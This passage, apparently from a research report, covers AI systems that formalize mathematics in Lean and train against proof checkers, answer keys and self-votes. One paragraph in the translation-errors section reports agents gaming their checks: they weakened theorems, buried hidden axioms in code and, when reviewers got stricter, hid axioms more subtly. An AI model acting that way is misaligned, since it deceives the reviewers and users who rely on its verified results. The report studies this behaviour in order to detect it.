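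Gloeckle and colleagues, mostly at Meta, chose a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics that Mathlib mostly does not cover, and organised the work like a software project. "Sketcher" agents translated a chapter's definitions and theorems into Lean, putting the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should go. "Prover" agents then wrote the proofs. Two reviewer agents read every change, one to check the mathematics and the other to check the code quality. In a week, the project used about 30,000 agents, nearly half of them reviewers, and finished all 340 target definitions and theorems.

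In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 26 open-access textbooks with a system called AutoformBot. A planning agent reads each book and draws up a graph of which results depend on which, so that work on a theorem starts only after the definitions it needs have been formalized. The resulting library contains over 45,000 declarations, Lean's term for definitions, theorems and the like.

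| Project | Text | Main model | Lines of code | Targets completed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 241 pages of topology | ChatGPT 5.2 | 130,000 in two weeks | Unfinished; over 1,500 results proved | About $100 in subscriptions |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | 500 pages of combinatorics | Claude 4.5 Opus | 130,000 | 340 of 340 | About $100,000 |
| Rammal and colleagues | 26 textbooks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 484,000 | 2,855 of 4,007 | 183 billion tokens |

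The thousandfold difference in cost between the first two projects is misleading. Urban paid a flat subscription, and by his measurement his model calls would have cost much more than $100 if billed individually. Gloeckle and colleagues estimated their cost at per-token prices, and about half of their input tokens went to agents that were cut off when the system had to restart. Their $100,000 estimate is also rough because it assumes that the provider gave a discount for text the model had already processed. Without that discount, the estimate would be $430,000.

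AutoformBot's results are relevant to two of Szegedy's worries, stalling and failing to cross into new fields. The textbooks it worked on cover analysis, algebra, geometry, number theory, probability and more, and it completed at least 40% of the targets in each book, though its results varied widely. In real analysis it completed 175 of 177 targets with about 2,200 lines of code, or 13 lines per completed target. In Lie groups, a subject that combines algebra with geometry, it completed 74 of 185 with about 50,600 lines, or 684 per completed target, and that book took a quarter of all the tokens.

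The likely reason, according to Rammal and colleagues, is that the hardest statements often need background that neither Mathlib nor the textbook provides. They stopped work on each book when further successes became too expensive, and they finished none of the 26. So AutoformBot can make progress in almost any field, but it stalls where Mathlib's coverage ends. Its high scores depend partly on Mathlib, which people wrote over many years.

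### How often the translation is wrong

An agent can finish a target without translating it faithfully, and the people running these projects found many bad translations. The worst trouble in the combinatorics book involved the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for rearranging the numbers in a table, which the book takes five pages to define. Agents wrote two formal definitions of it, and both were wrong. One ignored a condition for choosing which entries to change, and the other picked entries from the wrong end of the row. Agents then proved whichever theorems held for the faulty definitions. When a theorem was false under those definitions, an agent would leave a note or a counterexample, but no agent traced the problem back to the definitions themselves.

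Some bad translations came from agents gaming the checks, which is to be expected when a system rewards whatever passes them. Rammal and colleagues describe agents that weakened a theorem, hid an axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof) deep in the code, or replaced a difficult object such as a manifold with something much simpler. Stricter reviewers reduced this, but the agents then hid their axioms more subtly.

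AutoformBot therefore checks translations in several ways. A program traces everything a theorem depends on and flags suspicious patterns, such as a hypothesis that assumes the conclusion. Another agent matches each statement in the book with its Lean version. Three language models then judge whether the Lean version is as strong as the book's statement and whether its proof is genuine. Human experts inspected one book and broadly agreed with these verdicts.

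The overall success rate of 71.3% doesn't measure how often the system translated faithfully, because the other 28.7% includes statements it translated well but could not prove, along with those it got wrong. A success doesn't guarantee a complete proof either, since a theorem can pass even if it relies on another target whose proof has a gap. And if the three judges all miss the same kind of error, some of the successes are unfaithful too. A better measure would be the share of accepted statements that mathematicians reject in a random sample from all the books. Gloeckle and colleagues checked their key statements by hand and were confident in the result overall, but they acknowledge that individual statements may still be wrong.

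### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger formalization, a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is an integer greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, using a large part of modern number theory. A group led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has been working on a formal proof since 2024. Anthropic's Claude wrote its formal proof in 11 days in August 2026, in 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

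Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from their work. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent proves a statement by assuming the simpler ones beneath it, and other agents prove those. Fermat's Last Theorem is at the top and counts as proved once every statement below it is proved.

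A false statement in such a tree cannot be proved, and everything above it has to wait, so agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes extracts from these reviews. Ninety minutes before the end, another agent's objection led one reviewer to find that it had approved a lemma that depended on a false cancellation. The mistake was roughly like concluding that x = y because 2x = 2y on a twelve-hour clock, where twice 1 and twice 7 are both 2.

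People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities, but supplied no other mathematics during the run. But Claude followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, and it adapted 106 of its files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization of part of the theorem.

The proof is probably sound. Anthropic rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project and found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's usual three. A separate tool, comparator, confirmed that the final theorem matches the one stated in a reference file written in terms of Mathlib. Buzzard's *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, reports that he also ran comparator and got the same result. Such checks are worthwhile because a bug could make Lean display a bogus proof as checked, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed days after the announcement.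 Anthropic had also run its proof through an independently written version of Lean's kernel, so the result is less likely to depend on a fault in Lean's own.

This shows that Claude can build an enormous proof, but it shows less about faithful translation than the proof's size suggests. In a proof of one theorem, only the final statement and the definitions it uses have to be faithful. The other 29,510 theorems only have to be proved and support the conclusion. In a formalized textbook, every statement is supposed to match the book. Many of Claude's intermediate theorems have famous names but are restricted versions, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as formalizations of the general results.

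The proof would not serve well as a textbook either. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude noted that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and that the published code has no comments. Buzzard, who was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved correctly, wrote that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work. But he was impressed that a machine could now formalize thousands of pages of the literature in 11 days. Anthropic likewise distinguishes this work from recent AI research on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

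### Translating a book without learning from it

Szegedy wanted a system that would get better at mathematics by translating it. In these projects, the models' weights did not change as they translated. Urban used a commercial subscription, and the two Meta teams paid for access to Claude. Anthropic could have trained its model on the Fermat proof, but its account mentions no such training. Rammal and colleagues suggest that formalization could supply rewards for reinforcement learning in the future.

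The runs left the model itself unchanged, but knowledge accumulated outside it, as when a book is put in the prompt. Each proved theorem could be used in later proofs. AutoformBot also kept written guides to past failures, which an agent had to read before retrying a task. When Rammal and colleagues removed the agent that wrote these guides, the share of targets completed on one book, for the same number of tokens, fell from 77% to 57%. The guides are thus an efficient way to learn from mistakes.

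Translating and proving can also help each other without any training. Anthropic reports that Claude formalized many of its recent results while proving them, and seems to use the partial formal proofs to test its ideas.

Other researchers have built part of Szegedy's loop on a smaller scale. Wu and colleagues trained a theorem prover on competition problems that their language model had translated into Isabelle, and the prover's success rate on a standard test rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. The translations helped even though most were probably imperfect, because a mistranslated problem can still be useful training.

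The prover in such a loop needs only the statement translated, not the proof, because it can search for a proof itself and use the kernel to check it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained this way on a very large collection of machine-translated problems.

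## Practising against a proof checker

The simplest way to bootstrap with a proof assistant as the verifier is a loop called expert iteration. It starts with a list of formal statements and a language model already trained on some formal proofs.

1. The model writes several proofs of each statement, say ten.
2. The kernel checks every proof.
3. The system keeps the proofs that pass and throws the rest away.
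4. The model trains on the kept proofs, predicting them token by token as it did its textbooks.
5. The new model returns to step 1, often with harder statements on the list.

Suppose the list has three problems. The model proves an easy one 100% of the time, a middling one 30% of the time and a hard one 0% of the time. Ten attempts at each give ten proofs of the easy problem, about three of the middling one and none of the hard one. Training on the easy proofs changes little, because the model already writes them reliably, and there are no hard proofs to train on. The model therefore learns mostly from the middling problem. Say the proof of that problem depends on choosing the right quantity for an induction, and training on the three successes raises the model's chance of choosing it from 30% to 80%.

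The new model may now be able to solve the hard problem. If the proof needs five such choices, the old model's chance of getting them all right was 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so ten attempts would nearly always have failed. The new model's chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That makes the problem a middling one, which the model can learn from in the next round. But if a problem needs a step the model never proposes, its chance of solving it will stay at zero however many rounds it trains.

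The method is several years old. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever introduced GPT-f, an early language model for formal proofs, in 2020. A later version practised by expert iteration and solved 36.6% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of formalized problems mostly from school competitions. HyperTree Proof Search, which explored many partial proofs at once, reached 41.0% in 2022. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) list both scores in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, along with 99.6% for their own system, AlphaProof, on a corrected version of the test.

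### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind modelled AlphaProof on AlphaZero, its program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position, so AlphaProof needed a huge stock of problems. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and DeepMind used them to train a version of its Gemini language model as a translator. DeepMind then improved the translator by having it translate problems that already had a trusted formal version. AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the trusted version, and the translations it proved equivalent became training material.

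The translator eventually turned about a million prose problems into some 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, 60% of its translations of sampled olympiad problems were correct. AlphaProof practised on the mistranslations too, trying to prove or disprove whatever statement it received.

Before AlphaProof began practising, its 3-billion-parameter network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, going through them about 50 times. It then trained on 300,000 individual proof steps that people had written for Mathlib.

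These steps are called tactics in Lean. An unfinished proof has one or more goals, which are statements still to prove. A tactic either finishes a goal, as `omega` did in the earlier example, or replaces it with others. Induction, for instance, replaces "this holds for every n" with two goals, "this holds for 0" and "if this holds for n, it holds for n + 1". The network reads the current goals, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. Lean runs each suggestion immediately, and AlphaProof discards those that fail. The rest form a tree of partial proofs.

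To decide which branch to explore next, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here π(a) is roughly the probability the network gives to the tactic, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at this point, and c controls how much the search explores. Q(a) equals γ^(T−1), where T is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof by this route and γ is a number below 1, so shorter routes score higher.

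In this example, γ = 0.9 and c = 1, and the other figures are invented. A tactic that the search has tried eight times, with π = 0.6 and T = 5, scores 0.66 + 0.20 = 0.86. A second tactic that it has tried once, with π = 0.4 and T = 8, scores 0.48 + 0.60 = 1.08. The search tries the second tactic next because it has hardly explored that route, even though the route looks longer.

When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof must prove all of them, and its search concentrates on whichever looks hardest. Each tactic subtracts one point from the reward, but after a split, only the longest branch counts. Splitting ten steps into two branches of five therefore subtracts five points, while splitting them into branches of one and nine subtracts nine. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems evenly.

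AlphaProof chooses practice problems by the same logic as in the three-problem example. It favours problems that are new or that it solves only some of the time, and gives low priority to those it always or never solves. After failing a problem, it searches more on the next attempt. A tenth of its training mix is human-written proof steps from Mathlib, and the rest comes from its own successful proofs and disproofs.

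The main practice run took about 80,000 days of computing on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks, which is 219 years on a single chip. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more TPU days. During practice, AlphaProof's score rose steadily on problems outside its training set, so the loop meets the test for bootstrapping. AlphaProof also came to need less search. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps each, and earlier versions solved fewer even with far more steps. DeepMind kept Lean code out of the initial reading and removed practice problems that resembled the test problems, though Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the reading may have included prose solutions to some of the test problems.

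### Practising for a single problem

When search alone fails on a problem, AlphaProof can practise for that problem specifically. Gemini writes variants of the target, guided by 791 examples. For a theorem about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only the even ones, state a possible intermediate step, or generalise the claim. Further rounds build on the promising variants until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the target together, using the same loop as before. Some of the variants should be easy enough to solve occasionally, so the copy can learn from them even while it never solves the target.

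The table gives AlphaProof's scores on miniF2F, on 258 past olympiad problems, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

| Method and computing per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
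| Variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At 500 TPU days each, the 258 olympiad problems come to 129,000 TPU days, more than the entire main practice run. The table does not compare search and variants using equal amounts of computing, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the variants and how much from the extra computing. Extending search from two minutes to twelve hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 points on the olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam. If search had kept improving at that rate, a further thousandfold increase would have added about 12 and 13 points, while practising on variants added 14.6 and 16.7. On this rough estimate, variants beat plain search by only a few points, although search might well have levelled off.

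DeepMind tried the full method at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, using a system it had frozen before the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to the hardest.

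It then proved three of the five, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. Each took two to three days of practice on variants, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

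Few research groups could repeat work on this scale, but *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) rebuilt the main loop with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing and released all of its parts. The system practised on 96,967 machine-translated statements for 45 hours, mostly using a single machine with eight graphics chips. The best version solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. This is far below AlphaProof's score but above that of HyperTree Proof Search, which used about 90 times as much computing. Three practice runs finished within half a percentage point of one another on the validation problems, so the result does not seem to depend on a lucky run.

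### One lemma at a time

AlphaProof gets a response from Lean after every tactic. Many later provers instead write a whole proof before checking it, which suits an ordinary language model but gives it no feedback until the proof is finished. Others split the theorem into lemmas, smaller theorems that together imply it, and check each one separately.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, practises on theorems broken into subgoals. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the system uses two models to combine reasoning in prose with proof in Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2, from the same year, learns to revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages.

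*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system built at ByteDance. One model writes a proof in prose. A second turns it into a Lean outline, in which the main proof relies on at least three lemmas whose proofs are still missing. Lean can already check that the lemmas imply the theorem. A prover agent then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the system sends the outline back for repair. If it can do neither, the system breaks that lemma into smaller ones and tries again.

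The prover agent can send a lemma to Lean, search Mathlib or run a short program, up to 28 times per attempt. It keeps each lemma that passes, so an error message concerns only the current piece and the agent doesn't have to rewrite the rest. When an attempt fails, the agent can write a summary and use it to start again.

The agent practised partly on textbooks that ByteDance had formalized, including volumes from the series Graduate Texts in Mathematics. Before practice began, Chen and colleagues removed problems that the agent solved more than three times in a set of trial attempts and problems it could not solve under any prompt. Each proof that passed earned a reward of 1 and each failure earned −1, so the agent also learned from its failures, which expert iteration discards.

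The model's success rate on the practice problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its tool calls per problem fell from 15 to about 10. It also searched Mathlib less often while solving more test problems. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned some of what it used to look up.

The agent alone solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems, and the full system solved 580. Splitting theorems into lemmas probably accounts for much of the difference, but the full system also used more computation on each problem.

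According to Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, Harmonic's Aristotle used the proof checker to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. Chen and colleagues group Aristotle with AlphaProof as a prover that uses Lean at each step.

### Benchmarks run out

Results on PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from the Putnam contest, show how fast the field moved. When Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, announced it in July 2024, the methods his team had tried solved only 1 of its 640 Lean problems. The collection has since grown to 672. The table combines the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) with a later result that the company Logical Intelligence reports for its own system, Aleph Prover.

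| Prover | Solved, of 672 | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, a general language model | 28 | 1 attempt with 10 tool calls |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover, January 2026 | 668 | $68 on average |
| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | 672 | $74 on average |

According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five provers had reportedly solved all 672 problems by the end of September 2026. One of them runs on DeepSeek V4, a general-purpose language model, which suggests that a model trained specially for Lean is no longer necessary at this level. Aleph Prover's proofs used about 18 lemmas and took about six hours on average. The whole run cost roughly $50,000.

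PutnamBench can no longer separate the best provers, and neither can miniF2F, where several systems score close to 100%. Old contest problems also have published solutions in prose, which the models may have read, so a new contest is better evidence. In December 2025, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 new Putnam problems within nine hours. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover had solved 8 by the end of the contest and solved the other 4 over the following days. So these systems can prove new theorems of this type without a published solution to translate.

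A harder test, Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, appeared in June 2026. It collects difficult theorems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions. Axiom Math's prover leads with 264 solved, including John Milnor's discovery of a seven-dimensional space that can be deformed into the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Most of the theorems have published proofs, so the ranking measures skill at formalizing known arguments at least as much as finding new ones.

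### Where the loop breaks

The loop cannot learn from problems it never solves. Every remedy so far is meant to turn such a problem into one the system sometimes solves, through more search, easier variants or smaller lemmas. This doesn't always work. Even after practising on variants for 500 TPU days per problem, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the olympiad combinatorics problems, against 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

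A prover that trains successfully also runs out of useful problems. AlphaProof eventually proved or disproved all but a fraction of its 80 million statements, and a prover learns little from problems it has already mastered. Some provers generate their own conjectures to keep learning, but most still depend on problems that people wrote.

Missing definitions cause a different kind of failure. AlphaProof could not attempt most olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked basic notions, such as the incircle of a triangle, that were needed to state many of the problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80% of a set of graduate-level problems but only 33% of a set at the level of doctoral examinations or beyond, and Chen and colleagues partly blame gaps in Mathlib. They add that contest problems are designed to be solvable without any particular research paper, whereas new mathematics usually builds on many.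 Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts. A mathematician who gets stuck may invent a new concept, but AlphaProof's practice does not teach it to do that.

The kernel also doesn't reward insight. It accepts both a proof that checks a hundred cases one by one and a proof that explains the pattern, and the learner trains on either. AlphaProof's reward favours short proofs, but a proof can be short because one powerful tactic carries out many steps that the proof doesn't show. Many machine-made proofs also contain unnecessary steps. In a typical run, Kripner and Straka could remove such steps from 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. This report's definition of understanding includes being able to explain, so a system could practise this way for a long time and improve at only part of understanding.

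Still, the kernel checks proofs by the same rules in every round, however persuasive the learner's writing becomes. If the kernel is sound, mistakes like ALEX's with 2x + 6 = 10 never enter the training material. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* that this makes formal practice especially valuable in advanced mathematics, where there are few written solutions to learn from and even experts find proofs hard to check.

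This protection covers only what the kernel checks. Kripner and Straka found that a widely used program for connecting other software to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. A system that practises against a checker tends to find such flaws. NanoProof and AlphaProof therefore write out every finished proof as an ordinary Lean file and have Lean check it again from the beginning.

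## Practising with answer keys and self-grading

For Lean to check its work, a model has to write in Lean. It can also practise in ordinary language by solving problems with numerical answers and checking its results against the answers at the back of the book.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built a training loop on this idea for GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers had thousands of questions with answers but no working. For each question, they gave the model a few worked examples, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on it, and had the new model attempt the questions again. This is a form of expert iteration in which attempts are checked against an answer key instead of by the kernel.

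It has the same weakness with questions the model never gets right. So when the model failed, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

GPT-J initially got under 1% of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits. A copy trained on 10,000 sums without the working shown reached 76.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the loop raised the score from 3.1% to 10.7%, while training on the answers alone gave 5.8%. The hints helped the model learn addition faster but made little difference on the word problems, where the loop reached 10.1% without them. The loop did not work with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

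### Scoring an attempt against its neighbours

STaR discards failed attempts, but reinforcement learning can use them too. Much of the recent work relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their mathematical corpus. The model makes G attempts at one problem, and each attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The attempt's advantage is

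Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, by an amount that depends on its size. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises it for drifting from a reference copy.

If three of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The table shows other cases.

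| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success on a hard problem has a large effect, as does a single failure on an easy one. Problems that the model always or never solves have no effect, as in practice with Lean. Some researchers dislike the extra weight on extreme cases. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) mentions a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the single success would score 0.875 instead of 2.65.

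The main attraction of GRPO is that it needs less memory and computation than the older method, proximal policy optimization. The older method trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO instead uses the average reward of the group of attempts.

Training on worked solutions had already taken DeepSeekMath from 36.2% to 46.8% on MATH. Shao and colleagues then applied GRPO with about 144,000 questions and 64 attempts at each, using rewards from another model trained to score solutions. This raised the MATH score to 51.7% and the GSM8K score from 82.9% to 88.2%. On a Chinese test that had supplied none of the practice questions, the score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

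Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, returned to training with an answer key, on a much larger scale. They started with the base model DeepSeek-V3 Base and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format. For programming problems, test cases replaced the answer key. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

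Guo and colleagues tested the resulting model, R1-Zero, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when they counted only its most common answer from several attempts at each problem. Both final scores are far above the average human competitor's. R1-Zero's responses also grew much longer and came to include checks, fresh starts and alternative approaches, although they had rewarded only the answer and the format.

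R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues first trained R1, the version they released for general use, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. This lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and further training brought it back up to 79.8%. On the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. Grading against an answer key does not reward clarity, and training R1 to be clearer may have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

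### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. In GRPO that attempt would earn full reward, and since every token of an attempt shares its advantage, training would make the crossing-out more likely too. On 15/45 the same trick gives 1/4 instead of 1/3. Wrong answers will eventually discourage the habit if the practice set has many problems where the trick fails, but it may persist if such problems are rare.

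About 8% of Minerva's correct answers came with faulty working. Zelikman and colleagues found that such answers can ruin the training. They made GPT-J's attempts more varied, hoping it would solve more problems. It reached more right answers, but more of them by bad reasoning. After training on these attempts, its written working for sums became nonsense and its progress stalled. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem in multiple-choice tests, where a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time.

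An answer key cannot grade a proof. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same conclusion, so only the argument can be right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers came close to full marks on contests like AIME but still frequently wrote invalid or inconsistent proofs. They also often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. A high score on final answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can write or recognise a sound argument.

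### Voting on the answer

Many questions come without an answer key. Zelikman and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the most common answer among many attempts might serve as one. There are many ways to go wrong, so wrong attempts should give different answers while correct attempts agree.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined this with GRPO. The model makes 64 attempts at a question, the most common answer becomes the key, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. This raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model had practised on the same test questions, without their answers, so 40.2% is not a score on unseen problems. But models that practised on one test also improved on the others, so they had learned more than the answers to that test.

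A model trained on an answer key produced by voting among its own attempts can become more accurate than the original vote. In a trial with a smaller model, the trained model's average single attempt beat the original model's vote by more than 20 points. This is possible because the key is updated as the model improves, using a new and more accurate vote among its latest attempts.

The method works even when the vote is often wrong because, according to Zuo and colleagues, wrong attempts that differ from the winning answer still correctly get a reward of 0. Suppose the true answer is 204 and eight attempts give 25, 25, 204, 17, 96, 310, 8 and 540. The most common answer is 25, so those two attempts are wrongly rewarded and the correct one wrongly gets 0, but the other five correctly get 0. In the AIME experiment, the vote initially found the true answer to only 37% of the questions, but 92%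 of the rewards were correct.

The 92% makes the method look better than it is. If a model solves 13% of problems, giving every attempt a reward of 0 would be correct about 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing. In the example, the two 25s have an advantage of 1.73 and every other answer, including 204, has −0.58, so training on that question can only push the model towards 25. The gains more likely come from questions where the vote is right, with some of what the model learns there carrying over to the rest.

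Zuo and colleagues also ran the method separately on MATH problems of each difficulty level, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

| Difficulty | Score before | Score after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

They conclude that the method depends on what the model already knows, because the gains shrink on the hardest problems. However, the first row shows that before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on the medium ones and wrote nearly four times as much as it did afterwards. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model learning to stop and state its answer, which is useful but doesn't make it better at mathematics.

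Voting fails when many attempts make the same error. If most attempts at 2x + 6 = 10 contain the novice's mistake, x = −1 wins the vote, training rewards it, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it is a particular danger on complex problems, where most attempts may share a systematic error. A vote can also go wrong because of an unlucky sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two causes. More attempts will correct an unlucky sample, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, they only make the wrong result more certain. In that case, an outside check helps, such as a program that substitutes the answer back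 into the equation.

### When judging is easier than solving

Voting helps because the vote is right more often than a single attempt. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that captures this for any way of judging attempts, the generation-verification gap. Let f be the model that makes the attempts and g the model that judges them. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

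where J is average accuracy. When a model judges its own work, f and g are the same.

For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and 40 are right. Judging its own attempts, it accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The accepted attempts are 60% right, compared with 40% for the whole set, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the model had accepted half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, the accepted attempts would also be 40% right, and the gap would be zero. The gap is negative when a model accepts a larger share of the wrong attempts than of the right ones.

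Self-grading depends on this gap because the model learns to imitate the attempts it accepted. Its new accuracy should be about its old accuracy plus the gap, minus whatever the training fails to pass on. If the gap is zero, the model is training on a random sample of its own output, and a negative gap makes it worse.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of base models, with 128 attempts at each problem. In one version the model explained its judgement and gave each attempt a score from 1 to 10, which is the basic method of models that reward themselves. Here are the main findings:

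- Small models such as Llama-2 7B had no positive gap under nearly any method of judging, although they solved some of the problems. Medium and large ones did have a gap on mathematics if they reasoned before judging.
- The gap was usually small. For the Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters, single methods of judging gave 2.1 to 2.5 points, and accepting only attempts that passed all three gave 3.7.
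- On trivia questions the gap was below one point for every model. To recognise the right answer, a model needs the same fact that it needs to produce it.
- On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a clear gap, but it was large. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and its accepted attempts were about 26% right.

The sudoku result is surprising because a solution is much easier to check than to find. Song and colleagues suspect that the models' training text included many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku. If so, a model's ability to grade its own practice also comes partly from the text it was trained on.

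Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of attempting, judging and training. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed fell. They think the judge may have rejected correct but unusual answers, so that the model settled on wrong answers to some questions. Models most often scored their own work 10 out of 10, so the scores gave little basis for choosing between answers. STaR-style training may make this worse, since *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

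These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zuo and colleagues, whose models kept improving long after the original vote. A vote among 64 attempts carries more information than a single score for each attempt, which may keep the gap open for longer. But Song and colleagues also found that some of the first round's gain came from learning the required answer format, and they excluded that part from the gap. Zuo and colleagues did not correct their headline scores for this.

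When Song and colleagues used different models to solve and to judge, the gap was larger with more capable judges and smaller with more capable solvers, whose remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A solver that practises against a fixed judge therefore gets less useful feedback as it improves, so the judge has to improve as well for the solver to keep learning.

### Training a grader of proofs

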